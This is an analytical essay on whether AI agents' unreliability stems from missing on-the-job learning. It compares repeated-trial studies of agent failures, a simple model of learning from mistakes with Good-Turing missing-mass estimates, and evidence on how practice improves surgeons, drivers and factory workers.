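Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2025 that the company had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". According to Transformer, his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Amodei has also suggested that in-context learning might be enough. By July 2026 the field largely treated continual learning as a problem of managing context, according to *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026).

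Patel describes the reasoning behind this bet sympathetically. Models need vastly more examples than people do during training, but a developer can train a model once and use it in billions of sessions. A user needs the model to learn quickly within a session, and models have become better at this as developers have trained them on longer and harder tasks. An agent with six months of work in its context might then need no new weights. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* adds that reasoning models can sometimes correct their own mistakes while they work, and that these corrections could help with later problems if they stayed in the context.

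Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, estimated how much context this would take. An agent that accumulated 30,000 tokens a day would need 15 million tokens for 500 days. At 320 kilobytes per token, Patel's figure for Llama 3 70B, that would take 4.8 terabytes. A single agent would then use about a third of the fast memory in a GB200 NVL72, one of Nvidia's rack-sized systems. This is expensive but not absurd, and newer models can store their context more compactly. Patel himself doesn't think model design is fundamentally the bottleneck.

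However, 30,000 tokens a day is not much for a busy agent. If each of the bank's 1,000 daily requests took 10,000 tokens, the agent would use up the 15 million tokens in a day and a half. It would have to keep the lessons and discard most of the transcripts, and like any note-taker, it would have to judge what will matter later. Epoch AI concedes that a text summary loses some detail about how people do a task, but doesn't think this necessarily defeats the approach. Nesov thinks an agent could safely lose a lot of detail. Someone who read a book a year ago has forgotten the words but may have kept the skills, and he thinks an agent's context only has to work as well as that person's memory.

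It is also unclear how well models use very long contexts. One reader replied to Nesov that the useful length was probably no more than a few hundred thousand tokens at the time, whatever the companies advertised. Amodei told Patel that quality can drop when a company trains a model on short contexts and then lets customers use long ones. Patel took this to suggest that skill at short tasks doesn't automatically carry over to long ones, though he said he might be reading too much into the remark.

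Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might learn, has a more basic objection. In a discussion of his essay *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, he compared in-context learning to a reasoner choosing among the hypotheses it can consider. More evidence helps only if the right hypothesis is one of these, and Byrnes thinks that for real continual learning the right one is far outside the set, however long the context. This seems a serious problem for an agent that has to develop a new science, but it is much less of one for an agent that has to remember a bank's rule about disputes, since any current model can understand the rule once somebody states it.

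Patel also objects that lessons in a context benefit nobody else. He estimates that developers use 30–50% of their computing power to run models for users, and they learn almost nothing from it that improves the models. He may be right about the waste, but it matters more for AI progress in general than for reliability at one workplace, because the bank doesn't need its agent's lessons to reach other banks.

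### Remembering a workplace and acquiring a skill

Nesov distinguishes remembering events from acquiring skills, which explains part of the disagreement. He thought agents were likely to get an effectively endless context in 2026 or 2027, which would let them remember everything that had happened at their workplace. In his view, this would not solve what he calls the "first day on the job" problem, because some jobs require obscure skills that have no use elsewhere. He thinks an agent would need reinforcement learning aimed at those skills to acquire them, and that better general training would make models good at everything standard but still leave them worse than people at adapting to specific jobs.

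The biologist in Patel's story has such a skill. An agent could remember how her laboratory prepares its slides, which colleague to ask about doubtful cases, and every slide it had seen. It might still be poor at telling a macrophage from a dot that looks like one.

If Nesov is right, Mowshowitz and Patel could both be right about different jobs. Notes and long contexts might remove most of the local failures in work that follows written procedures, but few in work that depends on a trained eye or ear. The boundary between the two isn't sharp, since Patel's model learned some of his style from a few rewritten paragraphs, and style is at least partly a skill.

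### Where the three views part

Patel, Greenblatt and the critics who trust existing methods disagree on four points that evidence could help to settle.

1. The kind of failures that remain. Greenblatt's view implies that most of them come from confusion and poor judgement, and Patel's that a large share come from missing local knowledge. One test is to take the failures of a capable agent and run the same tasks again with the relevant lesson in its context. If it now succeeds every time, it probably lacked the knowledge. If it still fails half the time with the rule in front of it, remembering the rule was never going to be enough.

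2. Whether people really become reliable by practice. Patel measures agents against employees who stop repeating their mistakes. Mowshowitz once paid a prestigious accounting firm to do his taxes, and it simply forgot to include his city tax. That is only one anecdote, but inexperience is an unlikely explanation for it. If experienced workers keep making slips of this kind, a similar residue in agents is weak evidence that they fail for lack of learning.

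3. Whether frozen models are closing the gap. If agents' failures keep shrinking from one release to the next, on jobs that none of them has done before, then Greenblatt's explanation looks better. Patel's argument implies that this progress should slow down once the remaining failures depend mostly on the particular workplace. Average scores could hide such a slowdown, because they mix tasks that need local knowledge with tasks that don't.

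4. Whether any present method learns well enough. Lambert and Mowshowitz expect improved versions of current tools to suffice, while Patel thinks that notes can't build up new skills. The value of a better memory also depends on the first point. If missing knowledge causes 80% of an agent's failures and its notes prevent half of those, the notes remove 40% of all failures. If it causes only 20%, the same notes remove 10%.

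## Which failures experience could remove

Even an agent with a perfect memory would sometimes fail. Remembering a mistake helps only if a similar situation comes up again and the agent would otherwise repeat the mistake. The benefit of experience therefore depends on which mistakes an agent makes and how often they recur.

### Missing knowledge, slips and new situations

The bank's agent handles disputes and credit limits in the wrong order until it is given the rule. It fails because it lacks local knowledge, which it could in principle gain from experience.

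The same agent has replaced lost cards correctly many times, but one day it sends a card to the customer's old address. This is a random slip, and the agent would probably succeed if it tried again from the same starting point. A note about the slip would contain nothing the agent didn't already know.

The agent may also meet a situation for the first time, such as a customer who wants to close a dead relative's account. If it fails, it may well lack local knowledge, but it could have learned that knowledge from experience only if it had already handled a similar request.

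Memory can fix only failures that repeat, and it can't fix all of those. Some tasks are too hard for an agent, so it fails every time. This looks the same as missing knowledge, but telling the agent the rule doesn't help.

### What an average hides

An average success rate doesn't show whether experience could remove an agent's failures. Of the two agents compared earlier, A has a 90% chance of success at every task, while B always succeeds at nine tasks in ten and always fails at the tenth. Both average 90%, but only B could benefit from remembering its failures, because A's are a random sample of its tasks. If B learned the right response to each task it gets wrong, it would never fail again.

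Milletarì and Kundu express the difference as a split in the variance of an agent's results. If ρ is the agent's chance of success at a particular task, then for a single attempt at a randomly chosen task

$$\text{total variance} = \text{average of } \rho(1-\rho) + \text{variance of } \rho \text{ across tasks}$$

The term ρ(1 − ρ) measures how much results vary when the agent repeats the same task. Both agents have a total variance of 0.09, but all of A's comes from variation between attempts at the same task, and all of B's comes from differences between tasks. A benchmark that runs each task only once can't separate the two sources.

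Running each task twice is enough for a rough estimate. Two copies of A would get different results on 18% of tasks, and two copies of B never would. *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (2026) reports that when two agents using the same model attempted the same task, one was right and the other wrong in 19% of pairs. About 30% of all answers in that study were wrong or missing. If every task had had the same 30% risk of failure, results would have differed in 42% of pairs. A little over half of the variation therefore came from differences between tasks, which puts these agents between A and B. This estimate is approximate because the 19% may leave out missing answers.

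### How often failures repeat in tests

Several other studies ran each task more than once, so we can work out how many of an agent's failed attempts were on tasks it never solved. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) analysed 22 models on Toolathlon, a set of 108 tasks in everyday and professional software. *Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) tested four models as they tried to fix 50 real bugs in open-source programs. The Thinkingbox results cover business tasks.

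| Source | Model | Attempts per task | Share of failed attempts on tasks never solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee | 22 models together | 3 | 85% |
| Mehta | GPT-5 | 5 | 68% |
| Mehta | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 5 | at least 40% |
| *One Success Isn't Reliability* | Qwen3.8-27B | 20 | about 22% |
| *One Success Isn't Reliability* | Kimi K3 | 20 | about 14% |

The range is very wide, partly because the number of attempts differs. An agent with a 20% chance of completing a task will fail all three attempts about half the time, so three attempts exaggerate the share of tasks it can't do. With twenty attempts, a task counts as solved even if the agent fails 19 times and succeeds once, so this measure understates how often failures repeat. The models also differ. The best one in Lee's data solved only 38.6% of the tasks, so many of its failures may reflect a lack of ability that later models have overcome.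 None of these agents was close to succeeding nine times in ten, so the figures are weak evidence about the failures that remain once an agent usually succeeds.

Slips are common, though. Given three attempts at each Toolathlon task, the same model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on 22.5% of the tasks. *ScienceIDE* (2026) reports such mixed results on 28.0% of a set of scientific programming tasks.

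Mehta examined repeated failures and found that GPT-5, which submitted a fix in every attempt, got all five fixes wrong on 19 of the 50 bugs. The wrong fixes for a given bug were much more alike than fixes for unrelated bugs, so GPT-5 was apparently misreading the bug report in the same way each time. All four models failed on eight bugs. On another 16, only one model failed repeatedly in this way. Memory seems most likely to help with those 16, because the other models' results show that the bugs can be fixed.

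General advice did little for GPT-5. Its success rate rose from 44.4% to 46.0% when Mehta told it to state its understanding of the bug before editing, and fell to 44.0% when he instead told it to write a failing test first. Mehta asked for more care without telling the agent what it had misread, so a specific lesson might have worked better. Tablan and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 specific lessons at the simulated bank, and it then solved 28 of the 57 tasks it had never solved without memory.

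All of these studies repeated identical tasks, whereas a bank rarely gets exactly the same request twice. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an error comes back in a different task. When an agent failed, a language model proposed a cause and built new tasks that kept the suspected trigger but changed the setting. For example, if an agent had analysed a data file but stopped without saving its report, the new task might be a database query that also had to end with a saved file. The researchers tested each of 94 proposed causes with at least three new tasks. For 20 causes, the error came back in at least two thirds of the new tasks; for 26, it came back in a smaller share; and for 48, it never came back.

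So only about a fifth of the causes looked like habits that an agent repeats across tasks. The rest may have been slips, peculiarities of a single task, or wrong guesses about the cause. Remembering a peculiarity of one task would help only if the agent got nearly the same task again.

Huang and colleagues also sorted 1,244 failures by cause into 565 groups, about two failures per group. If agents at work fail for such varied reasons, each lesson would prevent few failures. But the researchers deliberately searched for new kinds of failure, so their results probably overstate the variety.

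There is less evidence from real use. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) covers 20,574 programming sessions and finds that trouble between agents and developers, such as misread intentions, persists from one session to the next in the same code repository. This could happen because the agent never learns what the developer wants, but it could also happen because the project is difficult.

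Lists of failure types don't show which failures experience could remove, either. Thinkingbox attributes about 80% of failures to tool use, mostly to agents not recovering when a tool returned an error or a search found nothing. An agent might fail to recover because it doesn't know the company's systems or because it is careless.

### A simple model of learning from failures

The following model illustrates how these kinds of failure add up. It does not come from a published study, and its numbers are invented.

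Suppose that an agent's jobs fall into types, and that jobs of the same type call for the same lesson. The agent fails at a share q of the types when it first meets them. After such a failure, r is the probability that it keeps the lesson and applies it correctly when the situation recurs. It also makes random slips at a rate s, whatever the job. M(n) is the chance that the next job is of a type that the agent hasn't seen in its first n jobs. Its failure rate is then

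$$F(n) = q\,[\,M(n) + (1 - M(n))(1 - r)\,] + s$$

The M(n) in the brackets covers new situations, where memory can't help, and the other term covers familiar situations where the lesson didn't work. A task that is too hard for the agent counts towards q but has an r of zero, because no lesson helps.

How fast M(n) falls depends on how common the different types are. In many jobs a few kinds of request make up most of the work, followed by a long list of rarer ones. Suppose that the frequency of a type falls as one over the square of its rank, so that the second most common type is a quarter as common as the first and the third is a ninth as common. For the frequencies to add up to one, the type of rank k must have the frequency

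$$p_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

which gives about 61%, 15% and 7% for the first three. The agent has still not met type k after n jobs if every one of them was something else, which has probability (1 − p_k)^n. To get M(n), we multiply this by the chance that the next job is of type k and add up over all types:

$$M(n) = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} p_k (1-p_k)^n \approx \int_0^\infty \frac{6}{\pi^2 x^2}\, e^{-6n/(\pi^2 x^2)}\, dx = \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{6}{\pi n}} \approx \frac{0.69}{\sqrt{n}}$$

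After an agent has done 100 jobs, 6.9% of new jobs are of a type it hasn't seen. After 10,000 jobs, 0.69% are, so the agent needs a hundred times as much experience to make such jobs ten times rarer.

### Estimating how much is still unseen

A real company doesn't know these frequencies, but it can estimate M(n), which statisticians call the missing mass, from its own records. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces the problem to work by Alan Turing and Irving Good at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. The Good-Turing estimate is the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. If many types have appeared only once, there are probably many more that haven't appeared yet. If 22 of the bank's last 1,000 requests were the only ones of their type, the chance that the next request is of a new type is about 2.2%, which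 is also what the formula above gives for 1,000 jobs.

The estimate works well when frequencies fall as a power of rank, as they do here. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) proves that in this case the estimate converges as fast as any can, even if nobody knows how steeply the frequencies fall. The estimate is less dependable when rare types are much rarer than they are here. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) shows that for some such distributions the estimate's error can stay large relative to the true value, and that no other method works for every distribution. A bank would have to sort its requests into types first, which may be the harder part.

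### What the model implies for the dispute

The table gives the failure rate of an agent with q = 10% and s = 1%.

| Jobs done | r = 0 (no learning) | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| 100 | 11% | 6.3% | 2.6% | 1.7% |
| 10,000 | 11% | 6.0% | 2.1% | 1.07% |

With perfect retention, the agent removes most of its failures within 100 jobs. About 60% of the remaining failures are slips, and the rest come from new situations. After 10,000 jobs, almost all remaining failures are slips. With r = 0.5, the failure rate stays near 6% however long the agent works. A developer could get about the same result without any learning by releasing a model that fails at half as many types when it first encounters them.

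The rival explanations of unreliability are largely claims about these three numbers. Patel thinks q accounts for many of the failures that matter and r is low for today's agents, at least in jobs that depend on skill. Greenblatt's view implies that s is large on most tasks, or that lessons do little for an agent too confused to use them. Lambert and Mowshowitz think developers can raise r far enough by improving existing tools.

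Slips also set a minimum failure rate. If a bank won't leave an agent unattended until it fails on fewer than 1 in 200 requests, an agent with a slip rate of s = 1% can't meet that standard, however much it remembers.

Other methods can reduce slips without the agent having to learn anything. Lee found that failed attempts gradually drifted away from the tools that successful attempts at the same task used, and that one unusual tool call made another more likely. He estimates that restarting the worst third of attempts when they were three quarters finished would raise their success rate by 8.8 percentage points.

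Training can help too. In the Thinkingbox study, reinforcement learning on similar tasks that were not in the benchmark raised Qwen3.8-27B's average success from 51.7% to 60.8%. But Milletarì and Kundu found almost no change in the share of tasks it could solve at least once in 20 attempts. The training mostly made it more dependable at tasks it could already sometimes do. So practice can reduce slips if it changes the model's weights, even though a note about each slip would be useless.

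Good working habits, which an agent could keep in a note, might also reduce slips. In *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, agents that had checked their work more often on earlier tasks made fewer errors on the next one. If checking caused the difference, having every agent check as often as the top quarter did would have prevented about 7% of the errors. But experience alone didn't teach the agents to check more. They checked their work in 83% of their first ten tasks and only 68% of the later ones.

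### How well agents retain lessons

Published estimates of r disagree widely, partly because they measure different things. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) describes a coding agent that was given a written rule after each of nine kinds of error, such as leaving out a security setting. None of the errors recurred in 74 later exposures, which suggests an r close to 1. But the study covers a single deployment with no comparison group. The 74 exposures also seem to include every session after a rule was added, and some of those sessions may have given the agent no chance to repeat the error.

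*Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) follows 185 mistakes from three benchmarks. After the agent repaired a mistake and stored the lesson, 76.9% of the repairs still worked the second time it met the task and 67.3% the third time. For an agent that tried again without lessons, 52.4% and 42.9% of repairs still worked, so a good part of the apparent retention is luck. The percentages also imply that the learning agent repaired only about 52 of the 185 mistakes. It solved about 40 of the 185, or 22%, at both the first and second encounters. The r in the model covers all failures, including those from which the agent learns nothing useful, so 22% is closer to r than 77% is.

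*DeepEdu-F* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) followed an agent through 500 problems from a financial benchmark while it added lessons to a written playbook. The agent failed 142 times. Of these failures, 81% resembled at least one later failure, and 51% resembled at least five later ones. The researchers judged resemblance with software that compared descriptions of the errors, which may have grouped mistakes that needed different lessons.

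Much depends on whether agents keep failing to learn the same lessons. In the model, an agent that doesn't learn a lesson the first time never learns it. If each repeated failure instead gave the agent another 50% chance to learn, its failure rate would fall to 2.0% after 100 jobs and 1.1% after 10,000, nearly as low as with perfect retention. But then no more than about 3% of failures would be followed by five or more similar ones, far fewer than the 51% that Nguyen and colleagues found. Even allowing for their loose measure of similarity, this suggests that agents repeatedly fail to learn some lessons.

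### Sharing lessons between copies

A company can run many copies of an agent and let them share what they learn, which raises n faster than any employee could gather experience. If 100 copies each do 100 jobs and pool their lessons, each learns from 10,000 jobs, and with r = 1 its failure rate falls from 1.7% to 1.07%.

But pooling helps only with knowledge that the workplaces share. Suppose the 100 copies work at 100 different banks, and half of q concerns banking in general while the other half concerns the particular bank. Each copy then has experience from 10,000 banking jobs but only 100 at its own bank, and its failure rate is 1.4%. Patel made a similar point about the millionth AI consultant.

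Pooling experience helps more when more jobs are of unfamiliar types. If the frequency of a type falls as one over its rank to the power 1.5, instead of the square, 20% of jobs are still of an unseen type after 100 jobs and 4.4% after 10,000. An agent with perfect retention then fails at 3.0% of jobs after 100 and 1.4% after 10,000, so pooling removes about half of its remaining failures.

### Where the model goes wrong

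The model assumes that a lesson stays true forever, but banks change their rules. Suppose each rule has a 1-in-1,000 chance of changing between one job and the next. About 4% of jobs would then involve a situation the agent hasn't met since its rule last changed, and working longer wouldn't reduce that share. Even with perfect retention, the failure rate would level off at about 1.4% instead of approaching 1%. That estimate is optimistic because it assumes the agent fails 10% of the time in a changed situation, as it does in a new one, but an agent that follows the old rule would fail more often.

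Using the same q for common and rare types is also optimistic. Developers train models on common situations, so first-encounter failures are probably concentrated among the rare ones. If the agent fails at half of the types it still hasn't seen after 100 jobs, instead of a tenth, its failure rate is then about 4.5%, even if it remembers everything. Most of its remaining failures would be on types it hadn't seen before. More experience would reduce these only slowly, so the agent would do better to recognise unfamiliar requests and pass them to a person.

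Another assumption of the model is that somebody notices each failure. If nobody does, as with the unapproved hotel refund, r is zero no matter how good the agent's memory is.

Dividing jobs into types is the least realistic assumption. The lesson "No limit increase while a dispute is pending" covers one pair of requests, while "Check whether one request blocks another before starting either" covers many more, including pairs the agent has never seen. An agent that draws broad lessons therefore meets fewer new situations, as if its work had fewer types. But a broad lesson is easier to misapply, and it helps only if the agent works out each time which requests conflict. Sutskever complains that models generalise much worse than people. Poor generalisation affects the whole formula, because it makes an agent fail more often in new situations and learn less from each failure.

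## How much practice improves the reliability of human workers

Patel's argument assumes that people mostly stop making their early mistakes in a job, while agents keep making them. Studies of surgery, driving and factory work partly test the assumption about people by comparing how often things go wrong for beginners and for experienced people. They show how much the overall rate falls with practice, but not whether anyone repeated a particular mistake.

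### The learning curve and its floor

The usual formula for improvement with practice is a power law:

$$\text{error}(n) = a + b\,n^{-c}$$

Here n is the number of times a person has done the job, b is the part of the error rate that practice can remove, and c sets how quickly that part shrinks. The floor, a, is the error rate that remains however long the person practises. With a = 1%, b = 10% and c = 0.5, the error rate is 11% on the first job, 2% on the hundredth and 1.1% on the ten-thousandth. It falls by nine percentage points over the first hundred jobs and by less than one over the next 9,900.

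The earlier model of an agent that learns from its failures has the same form. If we replace M(n), the chance that the next job is of an unfamiliar type, with its approximation 0.69/√n, the failure rate becomes

$$F(n) \approx \underbrace{s + q(1-r)}_{a} + \underbrace{0.69\,q\,r}_{b}\; n^{-1/2}$$

Here b represents missing knowledge the agent can pick up, while the floor combines random slips with lessons the agent never retains. A person's errors could level off for either reason, and the curve alone doesn't show which. The model also assumes a constant rate of slips, but practice may well reduce it.

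### Surgeons

*The surgical learning curve for prostate cancer control after radical prostatectomy* (Vickers, Bianco and colleagues, 2007) studied 7,765 patients of 72 surgeons who removed cancerous prostates by open surgery. After adjustment for the severity of the cancer, patients had a 17.9% chance of recurrence within five years if their surgeon had done 10 such operations before, and 10.7% if the surgeon had done 250. Improvement began to level off at about 250 operations.

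Comparing new workers with experienced ones can overstate how much practice helps if poor performers leave. Suppose half of a bank's new clerks get 2% of requests wrong and the other half get 10% wrong, for an average of 6%. If all the weaker clerks quit within a year, the average falls to 2% even though nobody has improved.

Vickers, Savage and colleagues (2009), in *The surgical learning curve for laparoscopic compared to open radical prostatectomy*, tested whether results improve with experience only because some surgeons stop operating. They studied 29 surgeons who removed prostates by keyhole surgery. Cancer recurrence fell from 17% for surgeons with 10 previous keyhole operations to 16% with 250 and 9% with 750. Among the five surgeons who had done at least 250, the curve had a similar shape and the fall was larger, so departures can't explain the improvement. The result depended on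 the statistical model, though. The effect of experience was not statistically significant when the model included the year of the operation, and became significant again only when it also included whether the surgeon had previously done open surgery.

Surgeons who had done open surgery first got worse results with keyhole surgery. Among surgeons who had done 100 keyhole operations, a typical patient's risk of recurrence was 20.1% with those who had done open surgery first and 7.8% with those who had not. Vickers and colleagues suggest that surgeons may wrongly apply their mental picture of the anatomy from open surgery to what they see through the camera. If so, people also misapply old lessons in situations that look familiar.

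It is hard to say how many of the recurrences that remained on the plateau were due to surgeons' errors. The same group found that the most experienced open surgeons, with 1,500 or more operations, had almost no recurrences among patients whose cancer was still confined to the prostate. Better technique therefore probably could not have prevented most of the remaining recurrences, because the cancer had already spread.

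A floor is hard to distinguish from slow improvement. A power law with no floor fits the two open-surgery figures if c is 0.16, and predicts a recurrence rate of 8.6% after 1,000 operations. A power law with a floor of 9% fits them equally well if c is 0.51, and predicts 9.8%. The confidence interval at 250 operations runs from 7.1% to 15.9%, which is far too wide to decide between the two.

Surgeons using robots seem to improve much less with practice. *The Surgical Learning Curve for Biochemical Recurrence After Robot-assisted Radical Prostatectomy* (2023) covers 8,101 patients and 46 surgeons. Recurrence was 18.0% for surgeons with 10 previous robotic operations and 15.2% for those with 1,000, and the relationship with experience was not statistically significant. The researchers suspect that better training, including simulators, now makes surgeons adequate early in their careers. This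 would support the view that preparation can replace much of the learning on the job. But beginners in open surgery had about the same recurrence rate as the robotic beginners, so it isn't obvious that the robotic surgeons started out better. That comparison is rough because the two studies had different patients and defined recurrence differently.

### Drivers and factory workers

New drivers improve quickly. *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers* gives crash rates for the first two months and the first year after licensing. For drivers licensed at 16, the figures imply 13.0 crashes a month per 1,000 drivers in the first two months and 10.4 a month over the next ten. For those licensed at 18, the rate fell from 20.3 to 13.9. The review *Learning to Drive Safely* describes a rapid decline in crash rates for about six months and a slower one after that.

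Learning may not account for all of the fall in crash rates. The rates are per licensed driver, so they would also fall if people drove less or gave up driving. In *Why do drivers become safer over the first three months of driving?*, Day, Thompson and colleagues (2018) followed new drivers and found changes in their skill, their thrill-seeking and how they felt about their status as drivers.

Factory workers are more likely to be injured when they are new to a job. Kubo, Cullen and colleagues (2013), in *Piecewise exponential models to assess the influence of job-specific experience*, used company records on 81,301 American aluminium workers and measured experience from zero each time someone changed jobs within the company. Injury risk was 25–32% higher in the first year of a job than later, depending on how they handled missing data. Because injuries to the same worker are likely to be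 related, they allowed each worker a different underlying risk. This adjustment reduced the estimated effect of experience but did not remove it. It should also make the estimate less sensitive to accident-prone workers leaving, although that was not its stated purpose.

*Job tenure and work injuries* (Bena, Giraudo and colleagues, 2013) found a similar pattern among 58,271 Italian men in manual jobs. The men had 10.2 injuries per 100 person-years in their first six months with an employer and 7.2 after two years. Adjusting for earlier experience in the same industry barely changed the difference, which suggests that people learn something specific to the workplace. But newcomers may also get the most dangerous tasks, and the adjustments don't rule out that accident-prone workers left sooner.

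| Work | Levels of experience compared | Fall in bad outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Open prostate surgery | 10 and 250 operations | 40% |
| Keyhole prostate surgery | 10 and 750 operations | 47% |
| Robotic prostate surgery | 10 and 1,000 operations | 16% (not significant) |
| Driving, licensed at 16 | first two months and next ten | 20% |
| Aluminium production | first year in a job and later | 20–24% |
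| Italian manual work | first six months and after two years | 30% |

These falls are much smaller than in the model, where an agent with perfect retention removes about 85% of its failures within 100 jobs. They probably understate how much people learn, because some injuries and recurrences happen no matter how well someone works. But practice doesn't always produce a clear improvement. *The Impact of Job, Site, and Industry Experience on Worker Health*, a study of mining, reports that even the largest meta-analyses have had mixed findings on experience and safety.

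### Which errors practice removes

Records of nurses' mistakes distinguish missing knowledge from slips to some extent, which injury and recurrence rates don't. *Medication errors as malpractice*, an analysis of Swedish cases, compares 55 errors by nurses with up to two years' experience with 317 by more experienced nurses. Lack of knowledge contributed significantly more often to the newer nurses' errors, as we would expect if nurses learn on the job. Confusing one drug with another, which seems more like a slip, made up about 16% of the errors in each group.

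These are shares of all errors, so they don't show how often nurses in either group made a given mistake. They do suggest that practice may reduce slips as well as gaps in knowledge. Giving a drug to the wrong patient made up 25.5% of newer nurses' errors, against 10.7% of experienced nurses' errors, and forgetfulness or inattention more often played a part in the newer nurses' errors. Routine may free some of a nurse's attention for checking. Experienced nurses' errors more often involved acting beyond their authority, so experience may also encourage some failures.

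### Knowing one particular workplace

Patel's claim that new employees take months to become productive is partly about speed, and local knowledge can have a very large effect on speed. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR, an organisation that tests AI models, gave real issues from one of its own software projects to the project's maintainers, who had this knowledge, and to outside contractors without it. In four timed comparisons, the maintainers took 5 to 20 minutes and the contractors took 69 to 113, or roughly 5 to 18 times as long.

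The difference in quality was smaller. Maintainers judged two of the contractors' four solutions ready to use as they were and a third acceptable with trivial flaws, while the fourth needed minor changes before use. This suggests that, with enough time, the contractors could make up for much of what they didn't know. But four tasks is a very small sample, and the maintainers may also have differed from the contractors in skill, although METR thought its contractors were probably much better than the average software engineer.

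The contractors often lacked general knowledge, such as what a particular data tool was for. METR also tested AI models, all long since superseded, on the same issues. The models had this knowledge but seemed to have trouble with the wider context of the project. One issue required adding simple comments to ten files. It took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor an hour and a half, and the models failed in all 30 attempts.

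An agent might also make up for missing local knowledge by spending longer looking things up, but METR found that models at the time tended to assume they already knew how to do a task, and read the documentation only after something failed. Unlike a contractor who asks what a tool does, these models tended not to recognize that they lacked information until then.

### What the organisation supplies

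According to *Learning to Drive Safely*, learner drivers have low crash rates, and the rate is highest just after they get their licence. By then they have more practice but no longer have a supervisor in the passenger seat. So an inexperienced person can still be fairly reliable if somebody else catches the mistakes.

Supervision may also explain why trainee surgeons can be slow without being dangerous. In *Assessing the learning curve of robot-assisted total mesorectal excision*, a study of rectal surgery, all seven surgeons kept complications within preset limits throughout. The researchers could assess speed for five of them, who needed 12 to 35 operations to reach a steady pace. But *Learning Curve for Robotic Colorectal Surgery*, a review, cites a study in which complications did fall, from 27% to 6.3% after the first 15 cases.

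Written procedures can also help. The best-known example is the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist, whose 19 items include confirming the patient's identity, giving antibiotics on time and counting the sponges. According to *Evaluation of a countrywide implementation of the world health organisation surgical safety checklist in Madagascar*, deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients in the original before-and-after study. If the checklist caused this drop, it prevented almost half of the deaths without surgeons having to learn from their own patients' deaths.

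Later results were less consistent. *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital* cites an 8.5% fall in deaths in Ontario, which was not statistically significant, and a 23.3% fall in an Australian study. *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation* reports almost 30% lower odds of death at a hospital in Chile. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reports a 36.6% relative fall under Scotland's national programme. Non-surgical patients showed no similar trend, so a general improvement in hospitals is a less likely explanation, but the checklist was only one part of the programme. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist*, a review of 25 studies, found inconsistent improvement in adverse events after surgery.

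One reason for the inconsistency may be that a checklist works only if people use it properly. Berry, Edmondson and colleagues argue in *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination and Implementation* that surgical teams have to change their behaviour for the checklist to work, and describe a twelve-part programme to help hospitals do this. Other written rules have the same problem. *Active learning and sector-specific simulations mitigate the first-month injury risk*, a 2026 review, cites Canadian research in which apprentices often sidestepped safety rules to keep up production, unless experienced colleagues showed them how to balance safety and production.

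### When experienced staff leave

Some organisations don't seem to get worse when workers leave, which suggests that those workers don't carry most of the knowledge in their heads. In *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, Levitt, List and Syverson (2013) found that workers at a car assembly plant were important for acquiring knowledge but did not retain most of it themselves. The researchers say this is consistent with the plant's systems for measuring and improving productivity. Thompson (2007) went back to the original records of American shipyards in the Second World War, long a standard example of organisations that forget, and found much less forgetting than earlier researchers had reported, and possibly none.

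Other organisations do forget. *On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (Brachet and David, 2011) separates the effect of staff turnover from that of fading skills at ambulance companies, and finds that skills decayed considerably. *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?* finds that forgetting affected the gains in quality from 2,732 improvement projects at 295 suppliers to a car manufacturer. Perhaps a car plant can build a lesson into its equipment and procedures more easily than an ambulance company can write down what a paramedic has learned to notice. But most of this research is about productivity, so it is only indirect evidence about errors.

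### A fair comparison with an agent

People become more reliable through their own experience, and the improvement is large in the studies of open and keyhole surgery. But the evidence does not show that people mostly stop making their early mistakes. In most of these studies, more than half of the bad outcomes remained after people had gained experience, though workers could not have prevented all of them. We also cannot say how much of human reliability comes from individual learning, because employees usually get supervision, procedures and corrections from colleagues while they gain experience.

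Patel compares an agent with an employee who gets all of this help. At the bank, a clerk on the hundredth day may have a supervisor who explained the rule about disputes, a colleague to ask about odd cases, and a second person who checks large refunds. An agent that works alone has neither this help nor a memory. To isolate the effect of learning, the bank would have to give the clerk and the agent the same documents, software, checks and opportunities to ask for help, tell both about the same failures, and give them the same number of past cases. It should compare the agent's starting point with that of a trained person new to the bank, much like METR's contractors, rather than that of an experienced clerk.

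Suppose that under these conditions the clerk gets 4% of requests wrong on the first day and 2% on the hundredth, while an agent without memory gets 5% wrong on both days. On the hundredth day the agent's error rate is three percentage points higher than the clerk's. Learning on the job accounts for two of those points, and the other was already there on the first day.

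## How far reliability has risen without on-the-job learning

An agent without memory doesn't get better with experience, but the bank can replace its model with a newer one. The newer model has never worked at the bank either, so if it makes fewer mistakes there, the improvement can't come from its experience of the job. Comparing successive frozen models therefore helps test whether missing on-the-job learning is the main cause of unreliability. If it is, we would expect reliability to stall while other abilities grow. If Greenblatt is right that agents are mostly weak or confused, reliability should keep rising.

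Patel says that GPT-6 does basically everything far better than GPT-3 did, although he considers both narrow, so he isn't predicting a general stall. His argument is compatible with fast progress on tasks that need no local knowledge, but it implies slower progress on tasks that need a lot of it. To test the argument, we have to compare the two kinds of task, and most benchmarks contain only the first.

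### Longer tasks at a fixed success rate

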